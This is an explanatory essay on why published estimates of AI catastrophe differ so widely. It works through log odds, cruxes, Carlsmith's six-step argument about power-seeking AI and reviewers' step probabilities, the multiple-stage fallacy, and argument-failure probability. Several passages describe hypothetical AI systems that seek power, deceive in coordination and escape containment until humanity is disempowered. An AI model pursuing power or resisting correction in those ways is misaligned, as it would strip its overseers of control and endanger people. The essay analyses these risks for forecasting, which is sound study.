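# Finding the cruxes behind divergent estimates of AI catastrophe

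## What a crux is and how to compare two risk figures

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe for humanity. Such an estimate is usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and the published figures cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and about 20% for Elon Musk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists 0.38% for superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. It lists 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, while Scribner's article reports 10% to 20% for him. When Hinton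 gave the lower range on CNN in August 2026, he added that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

Suppose one adviser tells a regulator that the risk of AI catastrophe is 20%, and another says 0.4%. Averaging gives about 10%, a figure neither adviser believes. They may expect different technology or different reactions from governments, or they may expect much the same future but mean different things by "catastrophe". The regulator cannot tell which from the numbers, so does not know what to look into next.

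A *crux* is a claim or future event that would change someone's estimate of the main question if they learned the truth about it. Cruxes can help explain the gap between two estimates. We need a little probability to work out how much an estimate would change and whether two people would end up closer together.

### Odds, evidence and cruxes

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. It can also be written as *odds*, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. *Log odds* are the logarithm of the odds. In base ten, the log odds are 0 for a credence of 50%, about −0.6 for 20%, +4 for Yampolskiy's 99.99% and −4 for LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%.

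The log odds scale is useful because evidence adds up on it. A person's *prior* is their credence before taking some body of evidence into account. The *likelihood ratio* of the evidence is how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a test flags 80% of AI models with hidden aims and 8% of models without them, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone with a prior of 1% that a given model has hidden aims starts at odds of 1 to 99, multiplies by 10, and arrives at 10 to 99, or about 9%. Someone with a prior of 20% starts at 1 to 4 and arrives at 10 to 4, or about 71%. Each has moved one unit in log odds, so the gap between them on that scale is unchanged, as it would be after any evidence whose likelihood ratio they agree on. In percentage points, the gap has grown from 19 to 62.

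Percentage points are a poor guide to disagreement near the ends of the scale. A person needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 to move from 0.1% to 1%, but only 1.6 to move from 20% to 29%. In base-10 log odds, the first gap is nearly five times the second (1.0 against 0.2), although it is only 0.9 percentage points wide and the second is nine. Moving up 0.9 points from 20% takes a ratio of just 1.06. Getting from LeCun's limit to Yampolskiy's figure would take a ratio of about a hundred million. Log odds are useful for judging whether evidence could bring two people together because they measure how much evidence separates them. Percentages are still useful for other purposes, and someone weighing expected deaths should care ten times as much about the nine-point gap as about the 0.9-point gap.

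A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a standing panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods. The median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Two people who accept both numbers can still disagree about the overall risk. If, for simplicity, rapid and slow are the only possibilities, a person who thinks rapid progress is 90% likely must put the overall risk at 9.2%, while one who thinks it is 10% likely must put it at 2.8%. The speed of progress is a crux for both, and an unusually good one, because once they learn the answer they will agree, at either 10% or 2%. However, the answer may change one estimate much more than the other. Learning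 that progress is rapid would raise the first person's estimate by only 0.8 percentage points, because they already expected it, but would raise the second person's by 7.2.

Two people can have cruxes to find even when their total risk estimates match. Growiec and Prettner split p(doom) into four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over the important decisions, that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and, if they do not, that it later goes wrong and resists correction. Setting all four at 50% gives a total of 19%. Setting arrival at 100%, takeover and initial conflict at 30% each, and later failure at 50% gives 20%. Both sets are the economists' illustrations, not anyone's stated view. If such AI arrived tomorrow, someone with the first view would have to raise their total to 37.5%, while someone with the second would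 stay at 20%.

### Checking that both figures answer the same question

It helps to check that two forecasters actually disagree before looking for cruxes. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline, and wait. Harford points out that waiting is little help when the forecast is that everyone will die, but the first two requirements still apply. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list well-known p(doom) estimates and warn that many of the experts never specified a timeframe, and that "doom" ranges from extinction to permanent loss of power. Comparing AI risk figures also requires knowing what has to cause the event and what each forecaster assumes about the world in the meantime.

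*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the source of one often-quoted figure. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The table lists the survey's highest figure alongside one from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and three from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose overall estimates also appear in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

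| Figure | Event | Deadline | Cause | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% (Hubinger, in Harford) | All humans die | A decade from September 2026 | AI | None stated |
| 21.5% (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale intangible harm | Late 2030 | Dangerous AI capabilities, through misuse, misaligned goals or failure | No new AI-specific safeguards |
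| 62% (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | AI | None |
| 2% (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2050 | AI | None |
| 5% (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2050 | AI | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |

The event being estimated makes the largest difference. The 62% and the 2% come from the same panel, in the same survey, for the same year, and they can be consistent because the thresholds differ. The higher threshold is a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, while the lower is 50 people or a sum of money. The Delphi study's 21.5% is more comparable to the lower-threshold figure than to an extinction estimate, since a financial loss alone meets its definition. Saeri and colleagues doubt that their thresholds are equivalent, and suggest that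 an authoritarian regime nobody could remove might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their experts may also have had different kinds of harm in mind.

People tend to drop that "or" when they repeat the figure. The University of Queensland (2026), where the study's corresponding author works, kept all three alternatives in its announcement. But Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm "that could kill millions", and did not mention the financial threshold there. Amodei's estimate has also changed in retelling. Scribner describes the upper figure of 25% as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as the chance of human extinction.

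The deadline attached to an estimate can also change when someone restates it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's words about the next decade and a few lines later restates the claim as a chance of destruction by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% per decade would come to about 4% by the end of 2030 and 54% by the end of 2100. Few people think the risk is constant, but the calculation shows roughly how much the date alone can change a figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 for the same event.

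Cause is harder to define. The same experts gave 10% for a catastrophe of that size from any source by 2100, so AI accounts for about half of it. But a pandemic that terrorists start with a chatbot's help could be attributed to AI or to bioterrorism. Some panel members could hardly imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve AI, while others thought the other sources were substantial risks in their own right. Growiec and Prettner model only AI takeover and leave out misuse and accidents. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same disasters but report different numbers for AI.

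Readers can miss the conditions attached to an estimate, because a survey states them once and the headline leaves them out. The 21.5% estimate assumes that organizations and governments carry on as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. Someone who expects governments to act could accept that estimate and still give a much lower forecast. The Delphi figure is also a mean, while the other panel's figures are medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%.

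Disagreement can remain even when all of this matches. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models the same catastrophe question in September 2026, the models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### Belief and plausibility

Even when people answer the same question, they may mean different things by their numbers. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks a single probability is the wrong thing to ask for when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. To explain this, Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star when you have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank.

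Only one face certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. Two faces certainly have none, so the evidence allows at most 4/6, which is *Plausibility*. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones will say 1/3, since one visible face in three has a star. All three answers rest on the same evidence. If three advisers each gave a minister one of these figures as a "probability", the minister would see a fourfold disagreement about the die, even though the advisers don't disagree about it.

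Lohn proposes that experts divide their certainty about AI risk into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Belief is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, and plausibility is belief plus ignorance. To recover a probability, Lohn divides belief by the sum of belief and the certainty that a catastrophe will not happen.

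Lohn applies this to a study in which a skeptical group gave a 0.1% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe and a concerned group gave 25%. The skeptics may have had 0.05% certainty of catastrophe, 49.95% certainty of none, and 50% ignorance, while the concerned group may have had the same 0.05% certainty of catastrophe, only 0.15% certainty of none, and 99.8% ignorance. Those splits reproduce both published numbers, which differ by a factor of 250, even though Belief is the same in both groups. The groups would then disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups for such a breakdown.

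The example also depends heavily on Lohn's formula, which in effect divides the unknown part in the same proportions as the known part. Dividing it equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe is about as defensible, and it turns the same two splits into roughly 25% for the skeptics and 50% for the concerned. The gap shrinks from 250-fold to twofold with no change in the evidence. In the die example, someone who knows that the manufacturer never etches more than one star would ignore both rules and say 1/6. How people treat the unknown part depends mostly on their priors, and a p(doom) figure alone doesn't show how much of it came from those priors.

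Lohn acknowledges the proposal's weaknesses. Experts have much more practice giving calibrated probabilities than Beliefs, and both try to quantify something nobody can measure. The methods for combining experts' judgments also give different results. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of their judgment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will come, one standard rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at 4.2%, while another, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives 3% and 32%. Lohn also wants policymakers to ask, alongside the usual question, how strong the evidence is that catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. These two questions may be the more useful part of the proposal, since they need no new mathematics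 and the answers would at least show which side of the case two experts disagree about.

### Double crux

*Double crux* is a way for two people to look for the source of their disagreement in conversation. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques, popularized it. Each person looks for a claim that, if they changed their mind about it, would also change their mind about the main question. If they find a claim that does this for both of them, and they disagree about it, that claim is a double crux. They then argue about the claim instead of the main question, since it should be narrower and easier to check. If it is still too broad, they repeat the process.

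Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey doubted that an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into making protective rules. Someone with a high estimate might hold it because they expect governments to act too slowly. Whether governments respond to early disasters in time would then be a double crux. It is a fairly concrete question, and both sides can use past industrial accidents and pandemics as evidence.

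Not every disagreement has a crux. A person whose 20% estimate rests on a dozen weak considerations may be unable to name any single claim that matters much. People can also be wrong about what would change their minds. And for an event to work as a crux, both people have to agree at least roughly on what it would mean. The speed of AI progress worked well in the earlier example because both people accepted the 10% and the 2%. A serious but contained AI accident could instead push two people further apart, if one takes it as proof that the danger is real and the other as the warning that will finally bring regulation.

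Two risk figures can differ for four reasons. People may be answering *different questions*. They may agree on the question but disagree about *particular steps* on the way to catastrophe. Those disagreements become visible when each person assigns a probability to every step and multiplies them, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith did with a six-step argument. People may also have *different evidence*. They can share it in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly design the inquiry meant to settle their dispute, and Bayesian tests can help show whether private evidence explains the gap. Finally, people may have read all the same things and still differ because they started from *different priors* or hold *different standards of evidence*. For example, they may disagree about how much a long theoretical argument should change someone's estimate when there is no track record to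 check it against.

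## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and the reviewers who changed its numbers

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith split one argument for AI catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where he worked, then asked other people to assign their own probabilities to the same premises. We can compare these probabilities to look for the premise on which someone who estimates a 30% chance of catastrophe disagrees with someone who estimates 0.5%.

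The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make plans in pursuit of objectives and carry them out. They also have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would do for them. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The premises cover the period up to 2070, and every probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises hold, so they form a chain of *conditional steps*:

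1. *Timelines*: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. *Incentives*: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. *Alignment difficulty*: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. *High-impact failures*: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
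5. *Disempowerment*: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. *Catastrophe*: that loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities in order gives 65%, 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't involve all six steps. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach, so step 6 can be true even if nobody dies.

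Carlsmith argues for some of these numbers much more than others. The 65% for timelines is his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to replace it. He stays below 50% on alignment difficulty partly because training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He leaves a 35% chance that failures never reach $1 trillion, mainly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and make people more careful. He puts disempowerment at 40% because $1 trillion in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the loss of everything.

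He is also unsure of the total, which is about 1% with low-end values for every step and about 40% with high-end values. Apart from any single step, he worries that detailed visions of the future of this general type tend to be wrong. In May 2022 he raised his total to above 10% without giving new numbers for the steps. By then he had told one reviewer that he was thinking of revising step 5, because a world that has already suffered $1 trillion of damage from AI may be well on the way to losing control altogether. Raising that step alone from 40% to 78% would bring the total to 10%.

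### What the reviewers put in

Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters about the premises. They answered alone first, then challenged one another on a shared platform. Their figures below are medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI. His total comes from a shorter version of the argument, and his step figures are quick guesses from his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. All numbers are percentages, and the last column is the total each person or group reported, which may not equal the product of the steps.

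| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
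| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous academic | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
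| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest. People who expect powerful AI soon don't reliably give higher totals. The philosopher David Thorstad and both anonymous reviewers gave timelines a higher probability than Carlsmith did but reached lower totals. Thorstad's total is so small mainly because he gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. Apart from Thorstad and the anonymous academic, the individual reviewers differ most on timelines (10% to 90%) and on high-impact failures (10% to 95%). They differ least on incentives and on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

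The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith on the first three steps. Multiplying their medians through step 4 gives a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does over $1 trillion of damage by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 14%. For practical purposes these estimates agree, and most people would find either one alarming. The larger disagreement is over steps 5 and 6. Carlsmith thinks such a failure has a 40% chance of growing into permanent disempowerment, while the superforecasters think it has a 5% chance. They also put only a 40% chance on disempowerment being an existential catastrophe, compared with his 95%.

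Carlsmith regards step 6, where that last difference lies, as largely a matter of ethics rather than forecasting, which is one reason he gives for not deferring to the superforecasters on it. He moved only somewhat towards their total, because he hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far a record on short-range questions carries over to questions about 2070.

### Dividing a gap between the steps

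Take Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI. Their steps multiply to 30% and 0.52%, close to the totals they reported, so Lifland's figure is 58 times Aschenbrenner's. To find how much each step contributes, call Lifland's six probabilities p₁ to p₆, with product P, and Aschenbrenner's q₁ to q₆, with product Q. The ratio of the products is the product of the six ratios, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

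log(P/Q) = log(p₁/q₁) + log(p₂/q₂) + … + log(p₆/q₆)

Each step's share of the gap is its term divided by the total. The last two columns of the table below instead measure each step's effect in percentage points, by replacing Aschenbrenner's number with Lifland's at that step and seeing how far the overall estimate moves. "Swapped first" means the other five steps still have Aschenbrenner's numbers, and "swapped last" means they already have Lifland's.

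| Step | Ratio | Log (base 10) | Share of gap | Points if swapped first | Points if swapped last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 2.60 | 0.415 | 23.6% | 0.8 | 18.5 |
| Incentives | 1.13 | 0.051 | 2.9% | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Alignment difficulty | 1.88 | 0.273 | 15.5% | 0.5 | 14.0 |
| High-impact failures | 1.38 | 0.141 | 8.0% | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Disempowerment | 4.00 | 0.602 | 34.2% | 1.6 | 22.5 |
| Catastrophe | 1.90 | 0.279 | 15.8% | 0.5 | 14.2 |
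| Sum | | 1.761 | 100% | 3.6 | 80.9 |

The gap is 29.5 points. Timelines account for less than one point if we swap that step first and more than half the gap if we swap it last. Across all the steps, the first-swap figures add up to 3.6 points and the last-swap figures to 81. Swapping the steps one after another gives pieces that do add up to 29.5, but the size of each piece depends on the order, so someone could pick an order that makes timelines look like the real disagreement or a side issue. The log shares are the same in every order, and merging steps simply adds their shares. If we merge steps 4 and 5, for example, the merged step has a share of 42.2%.

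So Aschenbrenner and Lifland differ most on disempowerment, and their reviews give some idea why. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He expected humanity to benefit from many competing actors, better cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. Lifland expected the number of actors to make things worse, and thought Carlsmith had given this problem too little weight.

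Settling a step can still widen the gap in percentage points, as it did with the test for hidden aims. If Lifland and Aschenbrenner learned that APS systems were about to arrive, Lifland's total would rise to 46% and Aschenbrenner's to 2.1%. The ratio between them would fall from 58 to 22, but the gap would grow from 29.5 to 44 points.

The method also works with probabilities rather than odds. The two are nearly equal for small probabilities but diverge near 100%. Forecasts of 99% and 90% differ by a factor of only 1.1 in probability but 11 in odds, so the shares would not show most of that disagreement.

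### When the same step means different things

Comparing two numbers in the same column assumes that both people answered the same question. Carlsmith and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, both gave 80% for incentives, so that step contributes nothing to the gap between their estimates. But they had not agreed on what an APS system is. Garfinkel used the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example. One part of AlphaGo simulates possible moves and compares how they turn out, which Garfinkel counts as planning. Without that part, the network still picks a move in one pass, but Garfinkel doubts that this is planning in any sense that matters for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, replied that a big enough network might learn to run something like those simulations internally. After a long exchange, Garfinkel still thought that he and Carlsmith had not understood each other's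 views on planning.

Other reviews had similar problems of interpretation. One of the superforecasters gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. The anonymous academic's tiny figure for step 6 may come from a misreading of the premise. Soares substituted his own idea of a dangerous system for Carlsmith's, and noted that this probably moved some of his disagreement with Carlsmith from one step to another.

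Conditioning causes a subtler problem, because each person imagines a different world in which the earlier steps have come true. The anonymous engineer gave 10% for high-impact failures (step 4) and 90% for disempowerment (step 5), where Carlsmith gave 40%. The engineer expected people to catch nearly all failures before they reached $1 trillion in damage, so the 90% applies to a world where correction has already broken down. Multiplying steps 4 and 5 gives 9% for the engineer, 26% for Carlsmith and 1.3% for the superforecasters. Comparing these combined figures is safer when one step is so informative about the next.

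Soares and Carlsmith ran into the same problem when they argued about *warning shots*, meaning accidents bad enough to frighten people but not to wipe them out. Soares said that society would waste any it got. His example was the coronavirus, a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics that had not led to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He then imagined a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, and said he would expect research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that such an accident might provoke that response, but he didn't expect one to happen, because few systems would be capable enough to do that much damage and not capable enough to kill everyone.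 Their disagreement had moved from how governments behave to how suddenly AI abilities grow, a question that calls for quite different evidence.

The superforecasters' medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their totals was 1%. Both figures can be correct, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. Suppose three people answer two questions, one saying 100% and 20%, one saying 20% and 100%, and one saying 20% both times. The median answer to each question is 20%, and 20% of 20% is 4%. But the three people's own products are 20%, 20% and 4%, with a median of 20%. So Carlsmith's original 5% is either five or 25 times the superforecasters' figure, depending on which of their two figures we use, and a log decomposition built from the medians for each step explains only the 25-fold gap.

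### Whether long chains push estimates down

A more basic worry is that breaking an estimate into steps changes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named this worry in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

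One upset is weak evidence, since things with a 2% chance do happen. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is more useful than his example. He argues that people make three mistakes when they multiply the probabilities of a series of stages. First, they estimate the later stages without really assuming that the earlier ones came true, and even those who try find it hard to imagine how surprised they would be by then. Second, they forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can push the product as low as anyone likes.

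To see how much the first error matters, suppose half of all students pass all six of their exams and the other half fail all six. The chance of passing any given exam is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true chance of passing all six is 50%, because a student who passes the first exam is certain to pass the rest. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer if every exam after the first is assigned 100% instead of 50%.

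Soares suspected that the third error applied to Carlsmith's report and that its format had produced much of its estimate. Anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. The six-step and three-step versions of Carlsmith's report both give about 5%, which lies between those two values.

Carlsmith had raised the same concern in the report, and wrote the three-step version partly to check it. He gave the three steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. If the number of steps alone explained the low total, halving it should have raised the total. But this is a weak check, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

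We learn more from reviewers who were surprised by the product of their own steps. Garfinkel's steps multiplied to 0.4%, but he would have predicted a total closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiplied to 44%, but he reported 65% and attributed part of the difference to the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares's three steps (85%, 95% and 95%) gave 77%, and when he tried six steps off the cuff he got 69%. In all three cases, using more steps gave a lower number, as Yudkowsky would predict. We can't tell whether their direct estimates or their products are nearer the truth. Multiplying does seem to widen the gap between people's estimates. Kokotajlo's product is about 108 times Garfinkel's, while their direct estimates are only about 30 times apart. If someone's general outlook makes them a bit more hopeful at every step, multiplying six steps counts that outlook six times.

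In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) defended the method after Yudkowsky attacked his estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman answered that he *had* assumed at each step that all the earlier steps succeeded. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would cost too much, since a society able to scan the brain would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He conceded that his first version contained so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure for unlisted reasons. But he thought that two bad examples proved little, and pointed out that businesses successfully estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage of a purchase. That is a fair point about the method in general, but it is less reassuring about AI, because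 there are no past APS disasters from which to measure the probability of each stage.

Carlsmith replies to Soares that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, just after you win the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities of the three events, because treating them as one would hide how unlikely the prediction is. It takes skill to work out how many separate claims an argument depends on. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe depends on at least about three: powerful AI arrives, making it safe is hard, and humanity fails.

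### Counting the steps to survival

Soares thought that building a chain for the opposite conclusion was a better test than shortening the existing one. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of surviving to 2070, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares was illustrating the format and did not endorse the numbers, but they look no less reasonable than Carlsmith's.

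Carlsmith had also written a "positive" version of his argument, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This only restated the original in reverse. Humanity avoids catastrophe if *any one* of the six steps fails, so cautious answers still push the result towards safety.

Carlsmith replied that Soares's three conditions aren't strictly necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research culture if the problem turned out to be easy. If we keep the 22.5% chance that all three conditions hold, and assume humanity is safe when they do, the risk depends on its chance of surviving when they don't. The risk is 77.5% if that chance is zero, 39% if it is 50%, and 5%, which is Carlsmith's figure, if it is 93.5%.

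The same calculation works on Carlsmith's chain, where the unstated number is the chance of catastrophe if at least one of the six steps fails. Carlsmith adds only a percentage point or two for those cases, which implies that the chance is very small. It would have to be about 76% to raise his total to 77.5%. Much of the difference between the two framings therefore comes from a number that neither chain includes, the chance of catastrophe when events leave the listed path. People who think the world usually copes with problems as they arise will find a chain of failures natural, while people who think safety takes deliberate effort will prefer a chain of successes. This preference also separates organised groups of skeptical and concerned forecasters. Lifland made a similar complaint in his review, asking for more attention to what humanity needs to win.

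### Replacing each number with a spread

So far every step has had a single number. In 2022 Froolow, a health economist, argued that this was a mistake. The argument appeared in an essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable funder, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI risk. Froolow asked 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk to give probabilities for steps much like Carlsmith's, but without the 2070 deadline and assuming that powerful AI arrives. Multiplying the typical answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control.

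Froolow then built 5,000 imaginary forecasters. For each one, a computer picked a random respondent's answer to step 1, a random respondent's answer to step 2, and so on, and multiplied the answers. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to ask why we see no alien civilizations. Just over half of the resulting forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6%.

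The figures cluster at the low end because a single low answer can make the product very small, and multiplying by another probability can't raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the total unchanged.

However, the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% owes a lot to two choices Froolow made. The 1.6% is an average taken in log odds and converted back, which gives very low figures a lot of weight. The plain average of the same 5,000 results is 9.6%, and it is usually the right one for deciding what to do. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning a prize. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, and you should bet accordingly, but averaging the log odds gives 9%.

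Froolow also mixed answers from different people as though the steps were unrelated. If we multiply Lifland's six answers together, do the same for Aschenbrenner's, and average the two products, we get 15%. If we average the products of all 64 possible mixtures of their answers, we get 6%, even though the answers themselves are the same. Most of the mixtures combine an optimist's view of one step with a pessimist's view of another, which almost nobody holds. When commenters raised this, Froolow recalculated with each respondent's answers kept together, and the plain average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the 18.7% that the essay started from.

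The lopsided shape is harder to dismiss, since it means that hardly anyone may hold a view near the 17% average. Froolow concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is low or high and less on refining the average. In the survey, one of the steps that best distinguished low-risk results from high-risk ones was whether humans could contain an AI already trying to take power. It was also the only step on which the 14 self-described experts differed much from everyone else. The experts gave about a three in four chance that containment would fail, while the others gave roughly even odds.

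## The chance that the argument itself is wrong: from collider safety to AI

Froolow's 5,000 imaginary forecasters gave different numbers for each step, but all assumed the same list of steps. A real forecaster may think the whole argument is a poor guide to the future, a doubt that a table of step probabilities leaves out. Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, two of the three people whose sampling method Froolow borrowed, had worked on this problem ten years earlier, in a dispute about whether a physics experiment could destroy the Earth.

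The experiment was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva to smash protons together at record energies. Critics feared that the collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the planet, a speck of "strange matter" that turned ordinary matter into more of itself, or a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that spread at the speed of light. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (LHC Safety Assessment Group, 2008) found no danger, because the Earth, the Sun and much denser stars have survived being hit by cosmic rays, fast particles from space, with more energy than the LHC can produce. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) studied the black holes in detail and found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*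 (2017), physicists had still not published odds for a black-hole disaster, though Mangano had mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a figure like this is the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. Physicists make mistakes, and the chance that they have missed something is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. X can happen with A true or with A false, so P(X) is the sum of P(X and A) and P(X and not A). Writing each of these as a conditional probability times the probability of its condition gives:

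P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "assuming". A safety report gives only P(X|A). P(not A) is the *argument-failure probability*. We call P(A) a person's *trust* in the argument, and P(X|not A) their *fallback*, the probability they would give X if they learned the argument was unsound.

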